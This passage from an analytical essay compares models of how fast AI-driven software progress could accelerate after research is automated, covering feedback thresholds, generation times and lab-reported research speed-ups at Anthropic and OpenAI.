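These models' results appear to conflict because the models mostly answer different questions. Forethought estimates how much progress a company would make in a year after full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability* examines whether growth would keep accelerating forever, and Cunningham and colleagues examine whether the feedback is strong enough now.

Doubling efficiency today gives a more capable assistant to people who still do much of the work, but after full automation it would at least double the AI labour. The product in Cunningham and colleagues' condition is about 0.56 with a gain of 9% per point, but it could exceed 1 later even if improvements stay as hard to find as they are now. A product below 1 today is therefore weak evidence against an explosion after automation.

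Some takeoffs that are fast in Forethought's results are not explosions by Tadepalli's definition. If automation makes software progress 16 times as fast and r is 0.9, growth slows gradually, but the first year can still bring well over three years of progress. Conversely, an explosion by that definition could take many years to become noticeable if it began without a large jump.

The central estimates of r (1.2, 1.07 and 1) are too close together to explain much of the disagreement, especially since they measure different things. The larger differences come from the starting point, the treatment of experiment compute and the assumed size of the initial jump.

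The calculations above all assume a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a wider loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which the company spends on chips and data. That loop could sustain an acceleration even where software improvements alone could not, though building chip factories and power stations takes much longer than changing an algorithm.

### The time each round takes

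In the equation for the feedback loop, improvement is continuous, so more AI researchers start work as soon as efficiency rises. Ord points out that real feedback comes in rounds. A company has to develop an improvement, and often train and test a new model, before the improvement can speed up further research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

If A(n) is the level of AI after n rounds, then:

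A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

The function f gives the improvement made in each round. However steeply f rises, A is still finite after any finite number of rounds. If the improvement is A², for example, A grows extremely fast in rounds of fixed length, whereas in the continuous equation it reaches infinity at a definite date.

Growth can therefore reach a vertical asymptote, where the curve becomes infinitely steep at a particular date, only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Rounds of 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on add up to one year. But if the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though the rounds shrink towards zero.

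Ord illustrates the first pattern with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers work on making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the researchers' speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so computer speed becomes infinite after four years. The model works only if nothing stops the doubling times from getting shorter.

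The length of a round matters a great deal well before infinity. Take the earlier example with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, and suppose that algorithms improve all the time, but the company can use the improvements to run more AI researchers only at the end of each round:

| Length of each round | Rise in efficiency after a year |
|---|---|
| No delay | No limit (infinite after 11 months) |
| 1 month | 6 million times |
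| 3 months | 9,900 times |
| 6 months | 570 times |
| 1 year | 68 times |

In the last row, the company's AI workforce stays the same size all year, so there is no feedback. Shortening rounds from three months to one increases the gain about 600-fold, even though r is 1.25 throughout. These gains are far larger than the threefold annual improvement before automation, so a delay of a few months would weaken an explosion but not prevent it.

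Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching a vertical asymptote. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, its growth rate would rise forever, but its level would still be finite at every date. Economic models usually exclude this possibility because they make the pace of progress proportional to a power of A. In such models, any growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote.

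How short a round of self-improvement can get depends on what the AI is improving. Ord's examples range from seconds for rewriting the software around a model, to months for improving pretraining, to decades for replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines. The fastest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out unless the slower improvements were also made.

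If each round of improvement eventually takes some minimum time and makes AI better by a constant percentage, growth settles into a fast exponential. Ord considers this path plausible. The growth rate would climb as AI replaced slow human steps, stay high for a while, and fall as the technology approached its limits.

Forethought tested a related problem, the time needed to train each new generation of models. In that version, every time software progress doubles in speed, the company must use one doubling of efficiency to halve training time. The results barely changed, with a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 19% chance of ten years in one. But training time in this version can shrink without limit, so the test doesn't answer Ord's objection.

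Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These times would be more informative than growth rates alone, because a short period of accelerating progress can't show whether generations will keep getting shorter. Ord also notes that models based on efficiency leave out improvements in intelligence, which could make each generation more productive.

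### Research speed-ups inside laboratories

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their research. These figures describe an earlier stage than Forethought's simulations do, because people still direct the research and the companies are also adding chips.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

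Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this implies for a researcher's total output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that code and other work combine in a power law with equal exponents. Eight times the code and the same amount of other work then give 8^0.5, or 2.83, times the output. The exponent of 0.5 comes from the share of time spent on coding and is unrelated to λ, since the number of researchers doesn't change.

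The estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers use the time AI saves to do more of everything else. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between code and other work, they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code in less time. If code is a good replacement, they spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code. For elasticities between 0.5 and 2, total output rises by a factor of 2.75 to 2.91.

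The quality of the code matters more. AI may speed up routine code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough figure from an earlier METR experiment, the range falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Engineers may also be writing code they wouldn't have thought worth the effort before. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

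If Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 is used to account for experiment compute, researchers who get 2.5 times as much done speed up research by a factor of about 1.7. Doubling the pace would require them to be 3.5 times as productive. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace of progress. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by the autumn, which suggests that the effect kept growing, although AI may not have caused all of the increase.

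Surveys point in the same direction but are less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI as without it, but Redwood Research found it unclear what respondents meant by productivity. In a broader survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of an earlier experiment in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

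OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a measure closer to the number of researchers. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times the human labour alone. Research would then be about twice as fast under the square-root rule, and 1.5 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3.

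A day of an agent's work is probably worth less than a day of a person's when the work requires judgement. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Each active experimenter was running a record number of experiments, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures, because compute and the hardest tasks to automate are likely to be the bottlenecks.

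There are some signs that AI is getting better at judgement too. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best November 2025 model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and an April 2026 model's suggestion 64% of the time. Using only moments when people had chosen badly favours the AI, but it doesn't explain the improvement between models.

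Companies' growing stocks of chips make it harder to apply these results to a software intelligence explosion. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year if compute has an exponent of 0.45. That is nearly as large as the 1.7-fold gain from AI assistance in Kwa's central case. If the stock of chips stopped growing, AI would have to replace this contribution before it could accelerate progress.

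The code figures also offer a rough check on Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, which is a 15% increase in productivity per point on the capabilities index. Anthropic's code per person was about 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025 and 8 times by the second quarter of 2026. By Kwa's simplest method, researchers became 1.8 times as productive over that period. If Anthropic's best models gained six points on the index over the same period, productivity rose about 10% per point, compared with an average of 6.5% over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After allowing for experiment compute, these figures fall to about 5% and 4%. The effect of each point seems to be growing, but on these numbers it was about a third of the threshold.
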